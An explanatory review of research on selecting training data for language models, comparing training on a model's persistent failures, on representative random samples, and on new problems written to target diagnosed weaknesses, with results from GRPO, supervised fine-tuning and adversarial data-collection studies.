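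Sun and colleagues discard a photograph if none of the model's eight attempts overlaps the target enough to count as correct. They worry that the model would otherwise learn from differences between answers that are all wrong. Among the remaining examples, they favor those with the widest spread of rewards. They report that easy and medium examples work better for this task than hard ones, which shows that the preference for hard problems in mathematics doesn't apply to every task.

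Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, apply the same reasoning to open-ended instructions, for which another model scores each response against a list of criteria. When an instruction becomes too easy, they make it harder instead of dropping it. Before each pass through the data, a tutor model compares two responses to the same instruction. If it finds no difference in quality, it adds a requirement to the instruction and matching criteria to the list.

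On three tests of instruction following, this method reached an average score of 52.0, compared with 50.5 for training on the original instructions. Making instructions harder without checking how the model responds to them gave 50.2. The differences are small, and the reported margins of error cover repeated testing but not repeated training. Still, the results suggest that extra difficulty helps only when it suits the model. Kim and colleagues describe difficulty as depending on both the instruction and the model, so a ready-made collection of "hard" problems may be too easy for one model and impossible for another.

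A 2025 experiment by Yifan Sun and colleagues, which Pikus and colleagues summarize, gives more direct evidence for training on problems of moderate difficulty. Sun's team selected such problems as training went on and reused recent attempts to save compute. Across six combinations of model and dataset, they reached a target level of performance 25% to 65% faster than with ordinary GRPO. Some of that speedup must come from reusing attempts rather than from the choice of problems.

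### Why the hardest tenth can still teach the most

Pikus and colleagues found that a model improved more from training on the hardest tenth of a pool of problems than on the middle tenth. This seems to conflict with the evidence above, but they also attribute the result to mixed groups. Across their models and subsets, the share of training steps with a mixed group accounted for about two thirds of the variation in how much the models improved.

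The apparent conflict comes largely from the labels. "Hardest" and "medium" are ranks within a pool of school mathematics problems, and the researchers based the ranking on only five attempts per problem. A problem with a true pass rate of 20% fails all five attempts 33% of the time, so it can easily land in the hardest tenth. Yet a group of eight attempts at it will include both passes and failures 83% of the time.

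The middle tenth ranked in the middle for difficulty, but its pass rates did not stay near 50% during training. If they had, almost every group would have been mixed. When Qwen3-4B trained on these problems, only 24.5% of the groups were mixed, compared with 34.1% for the hardest tenth. A problem with a constant pass rate of about 97% would give the same 24.5%. For most of the run, the model must have been solving much of the middle tenth almost every time.

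Repetition can't explain this, because the model saw a typical problem only once or twice. A tenth of the pool is 747 problems, and each of the 1,000 training steps used one problem. Either many of the middle problems were easy from the start, or training on some problems quickly improved the model on others. If training did have this effect, a problem with a 10% pass rate at the start might have reached 50% before the model trained on it. Rad and colleagues treat each problem separately, which leaves out such effects. Where the effects are large, developers should choose harder problems than the formula recommends.

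Results from a weaker model support this explanation. Llama-3.1-8B started with much lower accuracy on the same pool, and 42% of its groups were mixed when it trained on the middle tenth. Training it on the hardest tenth beat training it on the middle tenth by only 0.9 percentage points, compared with 7.5 points for Qwen3-4B.

Both findings therefore favor roughly the same problems for GRPO, those the model fails often but not always. They differ when a pool contains many problems the model never passes, because selecting the lowest pass rates then fills the training set with groups the model learns nothing from. A simple safeguard is to require at least one success in 16 attempts, which keeps 81% of problems with a 10% pass rate but only 15% of those with a 1% pass rate. Adding a pass-rate ceiling of 75%, like the one Washbourne and colleagues used, leaves a wide range weighted toward failure.

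### Why supervised fine-tuning is different

Supervised fine-tuning pushes hardest toward the correct words that the model finds least likely, so its signal doesn't vanish when every attempt fails.

Suppose a solution has 20 steps, and the model has a 99% chance of getting each of 19 steps right but only a 1% chance on the other. Its pass rate is 0.8%, and about 6% of GRPO's groups of eight attempts would contain both passes and failures. If a teacher writes out the solution, supervised fine-tuning can train the model on the hard step every time the example comes up, and over four fifths of the total training signal will go to that step.

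The case for mid-range problems applies again when the training answers come from the model itself. Some developers sample several attempts, keep the correct ones and fine-tune the model on those, which requires at least one success. Preference training can also take both answers in a pair from the model's attempts, but only if the group is mixed, with at least one success and one failure.

In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) found that medium examples were almost as useful as hard ones for supervised fine-tuning on code completion, but they measured difficulty differently. They removed a line or a fragment from programs and had strong models fill each gap with plausible but wrong completions. Three other models judged whether each completion was correct, and the researchers considered an example harder when more judges accepted its wrong completion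 as correct. They drew 5,000 examples from each of three difficulty levels, with the same mix of programming languages and error types, and trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the correct completions.

| Training examples | Exact matches | Similarity to the correct code |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32.7% | 0.692 |
| Medium | 37.4% | 0.721 |
| Hard | 37.7% | 0.708 |

The test had 1,950 gaps where models are prone to invent names or arguments. Moving from easy to medium examples raised exact matches by almost five points, while moving from medium to hard added only 0.3. Medium examples gave the best results on the similarity measure. But the share of judges fooled by a wrong answer is a different measure from the trained model's pass rate, so this plateau can't confirm the peak that Rad and colleagues derived for GRPO.

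The gap between easy and medium examples is also less reliable than it looks. Before this training, the model had about 43% exact matches, so training on any of the three sets made it worse on that measure, although it improved the similarity score. In another run by Erfanian and colleagues, 5,000 randomly chosen examples gave only 18.7% exact matches, 14 points below the easy set, even though a random sample should contain examples of every difficulty. With so little data, something other than difficulty probably caused large differences between runs. With 16,589 examples per level, the three results were within one point of each other, so a team with that many examples would gain little from sorting them this way.

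## The case for training on a representative sample

Suppose 32 of the team's 40 persistent failures are questions about dates. If the team trains on those failures, or on other examples chosen because the model fails them, about four fifths of the training will concern dates, even if only one user in ten asks about them. The model will probably improve at dates, but it will get little practice at anything else and may get worse at it. Advocates of a representative sample would instead draw examples from the whole range of inputs, at random or by a method that includes every part of it.

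A random sample wastes training examples. The model passes 300 of the 500 items every time, so if the training pool resembles the test, about 60% of a random sample will be examples the model can already handle. A weakness that affects 2% of requests will get only about 20 examples in a sample of 1,000. The case for representative sampling therefore depends on whether experiments show that a narrow selection does more harm than this waste.

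### Five difficulty scores and a random baseline

*Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) compares random selection with selection based on five common measures of how difficult a training example is for a model.

| Score | An example counts as hard if |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | the model finds the correct answer surprising |
| Confidence | the correct answer has a low average probability during a trial fine-tuning run |
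| Variability | that probability changes a lot from one pass through the data to the next |
| Variance of gradients (VoG) | the effect of the input's words on the model's output keeps changing during the run |
| Pointwise V-usable information (PVI) | seeing the question makes the correct answer hardly more likely than a blank question would |

They used two models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and three sets of multiple-choice questions: Social IQa, CommonsenseQA and CosmosQA. Fine-tuning on the full training set raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points on all three, so there was something to gain from good selection. For each score, they fine-tuned on the hardest 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the data and compared the results with those from random samples of the same sizes.

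Random selection was competitive throughout and often the best method. Variability was among the best methods on Social IQa for both models, and VoG was the strongest score on the other two datasets, but a team would have to know in advance which score suits its data. Every score except perplexity also requires fine-tuning on the full dataset first, and PVI requires doing so twice, so these scores don't save compute. With most methods, including random selection, half the data gave about the same accuracy as all of it.

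### Measuring coverage

Pandia and colleagues suspected that the difficulty scores were choosing examples from too small a part of the data. To measure this, they took the model's internal representation of each example, a long list of numbers, and used a standard algorithm called k-means to group similar examples into clusters. They then compared P, each cluster's share of the full dataset, with Q, its share of the selected subset. Their measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

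JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2.

The sums run over all the clusters. The divergence is 0 if the subset has the same proportions as the full data and reaches its maximum of 0.69 if the two have no cluster in common.

Suppose a pool is 50% arithmetic, 30% dates and 20% translation, while the examples the model fails are 10% arithmetic, 80% dates and 10% translation. The divergence between the pool and the failed examples is 0.14. For a random sample with 48% arithmetic, 32% dates and 20% translation, the divergence from the pool is about 0.0003. Because the divergence depends on the number of clusters, Pandia and colleagues averaged it over many numbers of clusters, with ten random starting points for each.

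Random selection had the lowest divergence from the full data for every dataset, model and subset size. Across the six model and dataset combinations, the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90, so subsets that resembled the full data more closely tended to produce more accurate models. But each correlation combines subsets of different sizes. A subset with 75% of the data will almost always resemble the full set more closely than one with 1%, and it gives the model 75 times as many examples, so some of the correlation must come from size alone. Pandia and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that coverage causes the higher accuracy.

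They also built a selection method based purely on coverage. To choose 500 examples, it divides the pool into 500 clusters and takes one example at random from each. A cluster of 60 nearly identical questions contributes one example, and so does a cluster of three unusual ones. The method therefore spreads out the selection and removes repetition, but it doesn't reproduce the pool's proportions exactly. On the three question-answering datasets it did about as well as random selection, which makes sense if a random sample of fairly uniform data already covers it well.

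Tülu 3, a mixture of training data from many domains, is a harder test. Pandia and colleagues reduced it to 50,000 examples, fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on parts of that set, and tested the model on reasoning problems (BBH) and Python programming (HumanEval).

| Selection method | BBH, 500 examples | BBH, 12,500 examples | HumanEval, 500 examples | HumanEval, 12,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 11.5% | 48.3% | 6.5% | 31.4% |
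| Confidence | 45.2% | 48.0% | 15.7% | 29.5% |
| Variability | 7.5% | 47.9% | 14.9% | 30.6% |
| VoG | 45.7% | 48.3% | 30.5% | 32.3% |
| Random | 47.4% | 48.2% | 30.8% | 37.5% |
| One per cluster | 48.6% | 48.4% | 30.5% | 40.2% |

Training on all 50,000 examples gave 48.5% on BBH and 45.9% on HumanEval. The worst results came from small selections of hard examples. With 500 examples chosen by variability, the model scored only 7.5% on BBH, compared with 49.7% with 2,500. The 7.5% score may mean that the model stopped giving answers in a form the grader could read, rather than that it lost the ability to reason. In programming, selecting examples by difficulty score still gave results at least five points below random selection with 12,500 examples.

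The advantage of clustering over random selection was much smaller. Averaged over the experiment's five subset sizes, it was 0.4 points on BBH, 0.9 on HumanEval, and 0.9 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The experiment gives good reason to distrust difficulty scores on varied data, but only weak evidence that a team needs anything more elaborate than a random sample.

Earlier experiments also found random selection hard to beat. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) tested a range of methods for choosing 10,000 examples from large instruction-tuning sets, and none consistently beat random selection by more than one point. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) describes an exception, RDS+, which compares examples using a model's internal representations of them. RDS+ consistently beat a balanced random sample, and training on the examples it selected, about 6%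 of the pool, gave a score of 50.8, against 50.9 for training on everything. But with the compute for selection included, RDS+ was worthwhile only when selecting roughly 326,000 examples or more.

### From difficulty scores to wrong answers

None of the five difficulty scores uses a grader's verdict, and a model can get a question right even if it gives the answer's wording a low probability. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model failed the item, so the results are only indirect evidence against training on failures.

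Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, came closer by defining difficulty from right and wrong answers. They collected the answers of more than 4,000 language models to each of six tests and estimated an ability θ for every model and a difficulty β for every question. The estimates assume that a model answers a question correctly with probability

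1/(1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

They then sorted each test's questions into ten levels of difficulty, used supervised fine-tuning to train models on one level at a time, and measured accuracy on the other nine. Models improved most on levels close to the one they trained on. Training on the hardest tenth didn't reliably help with easier questions, and on BBH it made the models worse at them. Training on the easiest tenth didn't reliably help with hard questions either, so the results support training on a range of difficulties. But the training sets were small (a tenth of the GSM8K test is about 130 problems), and Kordi and colleagues didn't test mixtures of levels.

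Reinforcement learning gave a different result in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025). The researchers trained five models, each on one of five difficulty levels, and tested them on an equal number of problems from every level. The models trained on the two hardest levels did best overall and could still solve the easy problems. This agrees with what Pikus and colleagues found on school mathematics, and suggests that a narrow choice of difficulty does more harm in supervised fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning.

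### Questions written to fool a model

A few years earlier, researchers tested the value of training on failures more directly, with smaller language models. They paid people to write questions that a model would get wrong, then trained on those questions, which is called adversarial data collection. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomized experiment with 984 workers and 10,000 short Wikipedia passages. Some workers wrote questions about the passages in the ordinary way. Others could see a model's answers as they wrote and earned a bonus for each question it got wrong.

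The researchers built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each for the language model BERT. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT, the second was a random sample of the questions workers wrote while trying to fool it, and the third contained ordinary questions. All three had the same number of questions about each passage. They also tried adding each set to the 23,100 questions they had originally trained BERT on. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on four outside tests.

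| Training data | SQuAD | HotpotQA | BioASQ | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 32.5 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 7.8 |
| Questions that fooled BERT | 42.6 | 27.2 | 23.5 | 11.5 |
| All attempts to fool BERT (random selection) | 51.9 | 37.5 | 30.3 | 14.4 |
| Ordinary questions | 56.4 | 41.2 | 35.1 | 14.6 |
| Original + questions that fooled BERT | 47.6 | 34.4 | 31.7 | 19.9 |
| Original + all attempts (random selection) | 53.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 | 21.4 |
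| Original + ordinary questions | 57.0 | 43.3 | 38.8 | 19.4 |

Models trained on ordinary questions scored higher than those trained on adversarial ones on 9 of 12 outside tests, by more than ten points on six of them. The comparison between the two adversarial sets is especially relevant to the team because both come from the same workers and the same task. Keeping only the questions BERT failed lowered the SQuAD score by 9.3 points. Some of that loss may come from errors in the data, since a question with a wrong reference answer would also count as fooling the model, and the researchers had only about a fifth of the questions checked.

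Selecting questions that the model failed also changed what the questions were about. In one batch of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when", compared with 50 in a batch of the same size that had fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that workers learned to avoid dates because BERT was already good at them. Adversarial training did raise the scores of RoBERTa, a related model, by six to ten points on three other adversarial tests. DROP, whose creators had also set out to fool a model, was a partial exception to the pattern in the table.

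In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) asked whether adversarial collection would work better if it ran longer. Workers read one of ten paragraphs and wrote sentences that either followed from it or didn't, and the model had to tell which. One group wrote without a model, one tried to fool a fixed model, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 sentences per round for 20 rounds. The researchers tested the resulting models on about 1,000 sentences written by experts who weren't trying to fool any model.

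Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. By the twentieth, the model trained on sentences aimed at the updated model was ahead, with 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies about 79% accuracy for the latter. Retraining matters because workers can't keep using the same weakness once the model has learned to handle it. The sentences aimed at the updated model were also the most varied, with 25,600 distinct word pairs compared with 23,300 in an equal number of ordinary sentences. Repeated rounds therefore seem to correct some of the narrowness that a single round creates.

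But Wallace and colleagues estimate that each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, though adversarial examples were still better value in the long run. The benefit was also limited to new sentences about the same ten paragraphs. On two outside tests, all the models did about equally well. Kaushik and colleagues found the harm mainly on outside tests, so the two experiments conflict less than they seem to.

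### Hard examples that a model can't learn

Active learning is another way to concentrate on what a model finds hard. Developers pick the examples that look most informative from an unlabeled pool, often the ones the model is least sure about, and pay people to label them. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti et al., 2021) tested eight such methods with five models on four sets of questions about images. The methods brought little or no improvement over labeling examples at random, and some did worse.

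The researchers traced the problem to groups of questions that the models couldn't learn to answer. Some required reading text in a picture, some required outside knowledge, and others were too vague to have one right answer, such as "What is on the shelf?" when several things are. In the larger collections, the models gave the correct answer a low probability on 25% to 30% of the examples throughout training. The researchers inspected 100 of these examples from each of two collections, and all of them belonged to such groups. The selection methods chose these questions early because the models' predictions on them were uncertain, so much of the labeling budget was used on examples the models couldn't learn from.

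To test this explanation, Karamcheti and colleagues removed the hardest-to-learn half of the pool, which was mostly these questions. Active learning then needed only a third to a half as many labels as random selection to reach the same accuracy. Removing a quarter or a tenth of the pool helped less. The experiment supports selecting difficult examples if the model can learn from them. But the researchers could identify the unlearnable questions only by training on the whole labeled pool, which a team trying to label fewer examples can't do.

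### When hard examples are worth keeping

In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) found that whether to keep easy or hard examples depends on how much data the developers start with, which may explain some of these differences. They analyzed a simple classifier that learns to separate two classes of points with a straight boundary. Points far from the boundary are easy and points close to it are hard. If developers start with few points, they should keep the easy ones, which show roughly where the boundary runs, because a handful of points near the boundary would be a poor guide to its overall direction. If they start with many, they should keep the hard ones, which fix the boundary's exact position, because the easy ones are mostly redundant. The researchers saw the same pattern when they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small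 photographs.

The condition fits Wallace and colleagues' experiment well. Ordinary data worked better when there were few examples, and adversarial data worked better once there were hundreds for each paragraph. Kaushik and colleagues collected only about three questions that fooled BERT for each of thousands of passages, which is closer to the scarce case. The condition doesn't explain why active learning failed, because one of the pools had 400,000 questions and another had 900,000. The theory assumes that every example has a correct label and that the classifier can learn the true boundary. Neither assumption holds for questions that are too vague or beyond the model's abilities.

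What counts as "many" is less clear for a language model that has already learned from a vast amount of text. Sorscher and colleagues found that an image model with extensive earlier training could do as well when fine-tuned on a tenth of CIFAR-10, chosen by difficulty, as when fine-tuned on all of it. By analogy, a pre-trained language model might also need mainly hard examples, but Pandia and colleagues' results suggest that it often doesn't.

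In the theory, the benefit of training on fewer examples also depends on how accurately they are ranked by difficulty. If the model used to judge difficulty has a decision boundary 10 degrees off the true one, keeping less than 24% of the examples brings no further benefit, even with unlimited data. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. A list of failures based on five attempts per item is also an imperfect ranking, so a team should be cautious about discarding everything else.

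*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) presents a theory in which keeping only hard examples works best when data are plentiful and the source of the answers is reliable. Training on everything was best in the other three cases the paper simulated, which had scarce data, unreliable answers or both.

Dohmatob and colleagues use the theory to interpret earlier results on AIME, the mathematics competition. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 56.7% after training on 1,000 carefully chosen problems and 53.3% after training on the 59,000 from which they came. On the hardest AIME questions, however, accuracy rose with more data, from 28.4% after training on 1,000 examples to 52.1% after 10,000 and 64.9% after a million. They explain that the model was already strong on most AIME problems but weak on the hardest ones. The figures come from different training sets,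 so size wasn't the only difference. Still, they suggest that a small set of difficult examples works best for refining an ability the model already has, whereas persistent failures may mean it lacks the ability.

### Mixing failures with ordinary data

A team can train on both failures and a representative sample. Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, proved that selecting only the examples with the most extreme scores leaves out whole regions of the data, however large the pool is. They propose making the training set, for example, 90% selected examples and 10% a random sample of the rest, with the random examples weighted to represent all the examples that weren't selected.

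The weights can be very large. With a pool of 10,000 examples and a budget of 1,000, the team would take the 900 hardest and 100 at random from the other 9,100. Without weights, the hard examples would make up 90% of the training set despite being 9% of the pool. To correct this, each random example would need 91 times the weight of a hard one. The weighting removes the bias on average, but the outcome then depends heavily on which 100 examples the team draws. Ayed and Hayou note that their method doesn't always beat random selection.

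Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on an unweighted mixture that included the original data. On SQuAD, this narrowed the gap from 13.8 points to 9.4 between training on ordinary questions and training on questions that had fooled the model. Adding failures to the original data was much better than adding nothing, but adding the same number of ordinary questions was better still. Pandia and colleagues tried to combine representative sampling with targeting failures by taking the example with the highest perplexity from each cluster. This did no better than choosing randomly within each cluster, and did worse in some of the smaller selections.

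Ordinary data seems to help a model learn the target task as well as guard against forgetting. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) mixed general text into fine-tuning and reduced the earlier training on such text to keep the total number of steps the same. The best mixture was as effective as having 1.87 times as much target data for instruction following, 1.49 times as much for mathematics and 1.09 times as much for code. However, the target data covered whole domains rather than selected failures.

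Mixing therefore answers much of the objection about neglect, although it doesn't show that failures are a better use of the budget than more ordinary examples. A random sample of 1,000 from a pool like the team's test would already include about 80 examples that the model persistently fails. The team could raise that number to 250, spread over many topics, and still draw the other 750 at random. In Liao and Melero's translation experiment, accuracy was highest when all the terminology examples were hard, but making a quarter of them hard was enough for most of the gain.

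## The case for using failures to find a weakness, then training on new problems

If a model answers 13 instead of 14 to the leap-year question, that error alone doesn't show why it failed. But if the model also misses a dozen other questions about intervals that cross the end of February in a leap year, while answering similar questions about July correctly, it is probably leaving out the leap day rather than miscounting the ends of intervals. Developers can then write new leap-year questions for training and keep all the original questions out of the training set.

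A failed item may be too hard for GRPO to use, or may lack a worked solution. Developers can instead write new problems at whatever difficulty suits the model, and as many as they need. This approach works only if the failures share causes that developers can identify, and if data aimed at those causes teaches the model more than the same amount of other data would.

### From failed items to a weakness profile

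*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for shared causes of failure by turning a model's results on each test item into a written weakness profile.

First, a language model reads each question with its correct solution and writes a phrase for the ability it tests, such as "analyzing geometric relationships using trigonometric principles". A second model turns each phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then divides the questions into two to ten groups, using whichever number of groups separates them most cleanly, and divides each group again until no clear subgroups remain. A language model then names each group by summarizing the names of its subgroups. The result is a tree with the whole test at the root, single questions at the leaves and increasingly specific abilities in between.

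To find the weak nodes of the tree, developers choose an accuracy threshold τ and run a binomial test at every node. If a node has n items and the model answers c of them correctly, the test calculates how likely such a low score would be if the model's true accuracy were τ:

P(X ≤ c) = Σ (n choose k) τ^k (1 − τ)^(n − k), summed over k from 0 to c.

A node counts as weak if this probability is below 5%. Suppose τ is 40% and a node for calculating with dates has 50 items, split evenly between two child nodes.

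| Node | Items | Correct | Chance of so few correct if accuracy were 40% | Weak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating with dates | 50 | 12 | 1.3% | Yes |
| Counting days between dates | 25 | 3 | 0.2% | Yes |
| Converting between time zones | 25 | 9 | 42% | No |

The node for dates is weak overall, but the method adds a node to the profile only if all its children with at least 20 items are weak too. The time zones node is large enough to count and isn't weak, so "calculating with dates" would be too broad a label. The method moves down a level and adds "counting days between dates" instead, provided that all of that node's children with at least 20 items are weak.

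The test combines evidence from many items, so one attempt at each can be enough. If the model fails all six questions on an ability, the threshold is 40%, and a model with that pass rate would fail all six with probability 0.6^6, or 4.7%. Six is therefore the smallest group that can count as weak at that threshold. This is a serious limit for the team with 40 persistent failures. If those failures have ten different causes, a typical cause accounts for only four, too few to detect. By comparison, Zeng and colleagues used 4,000 problems to build their mathematics profile.

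Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the number of tests they run. If 200 nodes had a true accuracy of exactly 40%, up to ten would count as weak by chance. The researchers suggest allowing for this when choosing τ. A false alarm does limited harm in training, since the model gets extra practice at an ability that needed it less.

To check the profiles, the researchers invented results for an imaginary model with ten known weaknesses in mathematics, then tried to recover those weaknesses from the results. In one test, EvalTree scored 0.75 on F1, a measure that combines precision and completeness, while two earlier methods scored 0.64 and 0.52. The earlier methods covered almost all the weaknesses, but their labels were so broad that, on average, fewer than half the problems under each label tested one of the known weaknesses.

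Separate test problems only partly confirmed the weaknesses listed for a real model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model scored 16.7% on polynomial equations with complex roots, far below its overall accuracy of 48.7%, but it scored 46.5% on working with different numeral systems, another listed weakness. A low result can also point to a fault in the test. GPT-4 ranked low on a group of sensitive prompts because human voters preferred toxic answers to refusals.

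### Training on problems written for the weakness

At a threshold of 40%, Llama 3.1 8B had nine weaknesses on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to write 128 new questions and their solutions. Each question targeted one of the nine weaknesses, chosen at random, and they gave GPT-4o mini five related questions as examples each time. Supervised fine-tuning on this set raised Llama's accuracy on 1,000 other MATH problems from 48.7% to 52.4%, averaged over five training runs.

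That gain was 2.5 times the gain from 128 questions that GPT-4o mini wrote from only a general description of the test's mathematics. The general questions must therefore have added about 1.5 points, so targeting added about 2.2 points more, or 22 of the 1,000 problems. GPT-4o mini wrote both sets and they were the same size, so extra data can't explain the difference. The targeted questions also worked slightly better than real questions drawn from the 4,000 used for the profile. On DS-1000, a test of data science programming, targeted questions raised a DeepSeek coding model's accuracy from 29.2% to 36.9%.

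These results depend partly on how the method groups the items. With a different clustering algorithm, accuracy on DS-1000 reached only 33.4%, although accuracy on MATH was slightly higher, at 52.9%. The quality of the teacher probably matters too. GPT-4o mini solves only 49.1% of the MATH problems that require trigonometry in geometry, so some of its solutions on difficult topics may have been wrong.

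### Weaknesses that remain after training

A model may fail a problem before reinforcement learning but quickly learn to solve it once training begins. *SwS* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks for weaknesses during a preliminary round of GRPO, recording the model's accuracy on each training problem at every pass through the data. A problem counts as a weakness if the model's accuracy on it never reaches 50% and trends downward.

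For example, a problem that the model solves on three of eight attempts early in training and one of eight later would qualify. Read literally, the rule excludes problems that the model never solves, because their trend is flat, but Liang and colleagues describe the rule as covering those too. The rule selected 915 of 12,000 problems for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 1,905 of 17,545 for the 32-billion-parameter version.

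Llama 3.3 70B then lists the concepts behind each failed problem and writes new problems that combine concepts from the same category. For example, one failed problem concerned two points on opposite sides of a triangle's plane. A new problem based on its concepts is to find the distance from a point to the center of a circle, given the length of the two tangents from the point and the angle between them.

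The number of new problems in each category follows the model's failure rate there:

new problems in category i = total × fᵢ / Σ fⱼ,

where fᵢ is the failure rate in category i. If the model fails 15% of geometry problems, 10% of precalculus problems and 5% of algebra problems, geometry gets half the new problems, precalculus a third and algebra a sixth. This rule ignores how often users ask about each category, which advocates of a representative sample would consider a mistake.

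The researchers then filter out most of the new problems. Two language models rate each problem's accuracy, solvability and use of the intended concepts, and in the 32B experiment this step removed 78% of the problems. A reasoning model then answers each remaining problem several times. Its most common answer becomes the reference answer if it makes up at least half of the responses. Finally, the model in training attempts the problems, and the researchers keep those it solves 25% to 75% of the time, because GRPO needs both successes and failures.

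The last filter also catches faulty problems. One places D at the midpoint of BC and then makes BD three units longer than DC, and the model never reached its supposed answer. Liang and colleagues' example of a hard problem, with an accuracy of 6.25%, is also impossible, because it requires a line through a circle's center to be tangent to that circle.

The researchers added 40,000 of the surviving problems to the original training set and continued training with GRPO. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model for the same number of steps on the original problems alone. The table shows average scores on eight mathematics tests. Two of these are AIME competitions with 30 questions each, and the reported averages use a single run of each. The last column shows the gain when each AIME score is averaged over 32 runs instead.

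| Model | Original problems only | With new problems | Reported gain (points) | Gain with 32 AIME runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.4 | 42.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.7 | 56.7 | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.7 | 68.4 | 7.7 | 4.3 |

The gain at 32B shrinks most because the comparison model had an unlucky run on AIME 2025, scoring 6.7% when its average over 32 runs was 24.6%. The gains at 7B and 32B are still substantial. The new problems also helped the 7B model with its original failures. It solved up to 20% more of them than the model trained only on the original set, even though it trained on each original problem only a quarter as often. The largest improvement was in intermediate algebra.

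Liang and colleagues took their reference answers from stronger reasoning models, using Skywork-OR1-Math-7B for models of up to 7B parameters and QwQ-32B for the largest. They say their method doesn't distill knowledge from outside models, and the model in training never sees another model's working. But a team whose own model is among the strongest may have no stronger model to supply the answers.

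The researchers therefore also tested a generally weaker teacher, which answered 80.6% of 500 problems correctly. They then kept only the problems on which at least half of the teacher's answers agreed and the student gave that answer at least a quarter of the time. The teacher's most common answer was correct on 97.5% of the remaining 407 problems. This is accurate enough for training, but the filter drops the problems the student finds hardest. When a 14-billion-parameter model did every step itself, its average score rose by only 1.2 points, and its 32-run averages on both AIME tests fell.

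### More data or better-aimed data

The 7B model trained on 40,000 new problems, while the comparison model trained repeatedly on the same 12,000. The 10-point gain therefore combines the benefit of more data with any benefit of targeting weaknesses.

Liang and colleagues came closest to separating the two in an experiment with existing problems. They searched Big-Math, a large public collection, for the 40,000 problems most similar to the 7B model's failures and compared them with 40,000 chosen at random. The similar problems gave better results, but the model soon solved the random ones on every attempt, after which it could learn nothing from them with GRPO. The advantage may therefore come from difficulty rather than topic. A fairer comparison would use random problems that the model also solves 25% to 75% of the time.

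Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *CRAFT*, using supervised fine-tuning in finance and law. They generated about 1,000 training examples with each of three methods. One used the weaknesses that EvalTree found, another was their own method, and a control started from randomly chosen prompts without diagnosing weaknesses. The same teacher model wrote the answers for all three.

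Their own method groups grading criteria instead of whole questions. The diagnostic data come from PRBench, a collection of professional questions with detailed grading rubrics. Its finance section has 629 questions and 10,806 criteria, about 17 per question. A rubric for the leap-year question might check separately whether the model counts 29 February and whether it handles the ends of the interval correctly. The method would then put failures on these two criteria in different groups, even when the final answer is 13 in both cases.

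A language model describes the ability that each criterion tests, and the method arranges these abilities in a tree. After another model grades the answers, the method selects nodes with low pass rates and more than 30 criteria, at any level of detail. The table shows the average scores on six finance tests and seven legal tests, none of which the researchers used for diagnosis.

| Domain and model | Random | EvalTree | CRAFT |
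|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, Qwen3-4B | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 |
| Finance, Qwen3-8B | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 |
| Finance, Gemma-3-4B | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| Finance, Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 |
| Law, Qwen3-4B | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| Law, Qwen3-8B | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Law, Gemma-3-4B | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| Law, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 |

CRAFT beat random data in all eight settings, by an average of 3.1 points, while EvalTree beat it in only five, by an average of 0.7 points across all eight. Finding a model's weaknesses therefore doesn't guarantee better training data, and a group of failed questions may be too coarse to guide training. Rubrics also give developers much more evidence. With 17 criteria per question, the team's 500 questions would yield 8,500 results, although results from the same answer are not independent.

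CRAFT beat random data by 3.1 to 8.4 points in four of eight comparisons and by 1.4 points or less in the other four. Gupta and colleagues' error margins cover repeated testing of a trained model but not repeated training. CRAFT's average for Qwen3-4B in law was 53.0 in their main results but 50.4 in their comparison of ways to select nodes, and that 2.6-point difference is larger than any of the four smaller leads. The comparison of the three data sources also leaves out scores from before training, so it doesn't show how much any of them improved the models.

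### Choosing which weaknesses to train on

These methods choose what to train on mainly by how badly the model performs, but a severe weakness isn't always worth fixing. Training may not help with it, or may make the model worse at something else. Qwen3-8B had a slightly higher finance average after training on CRAFT's data than after training on random data. It was better at classifying financial text, but much worse on FinanceBench, which asks questions about company filings (12.7% versus 21.8%), and on TAT-QA, which requires calculations from tables and text (36.5% versus 48.8%).

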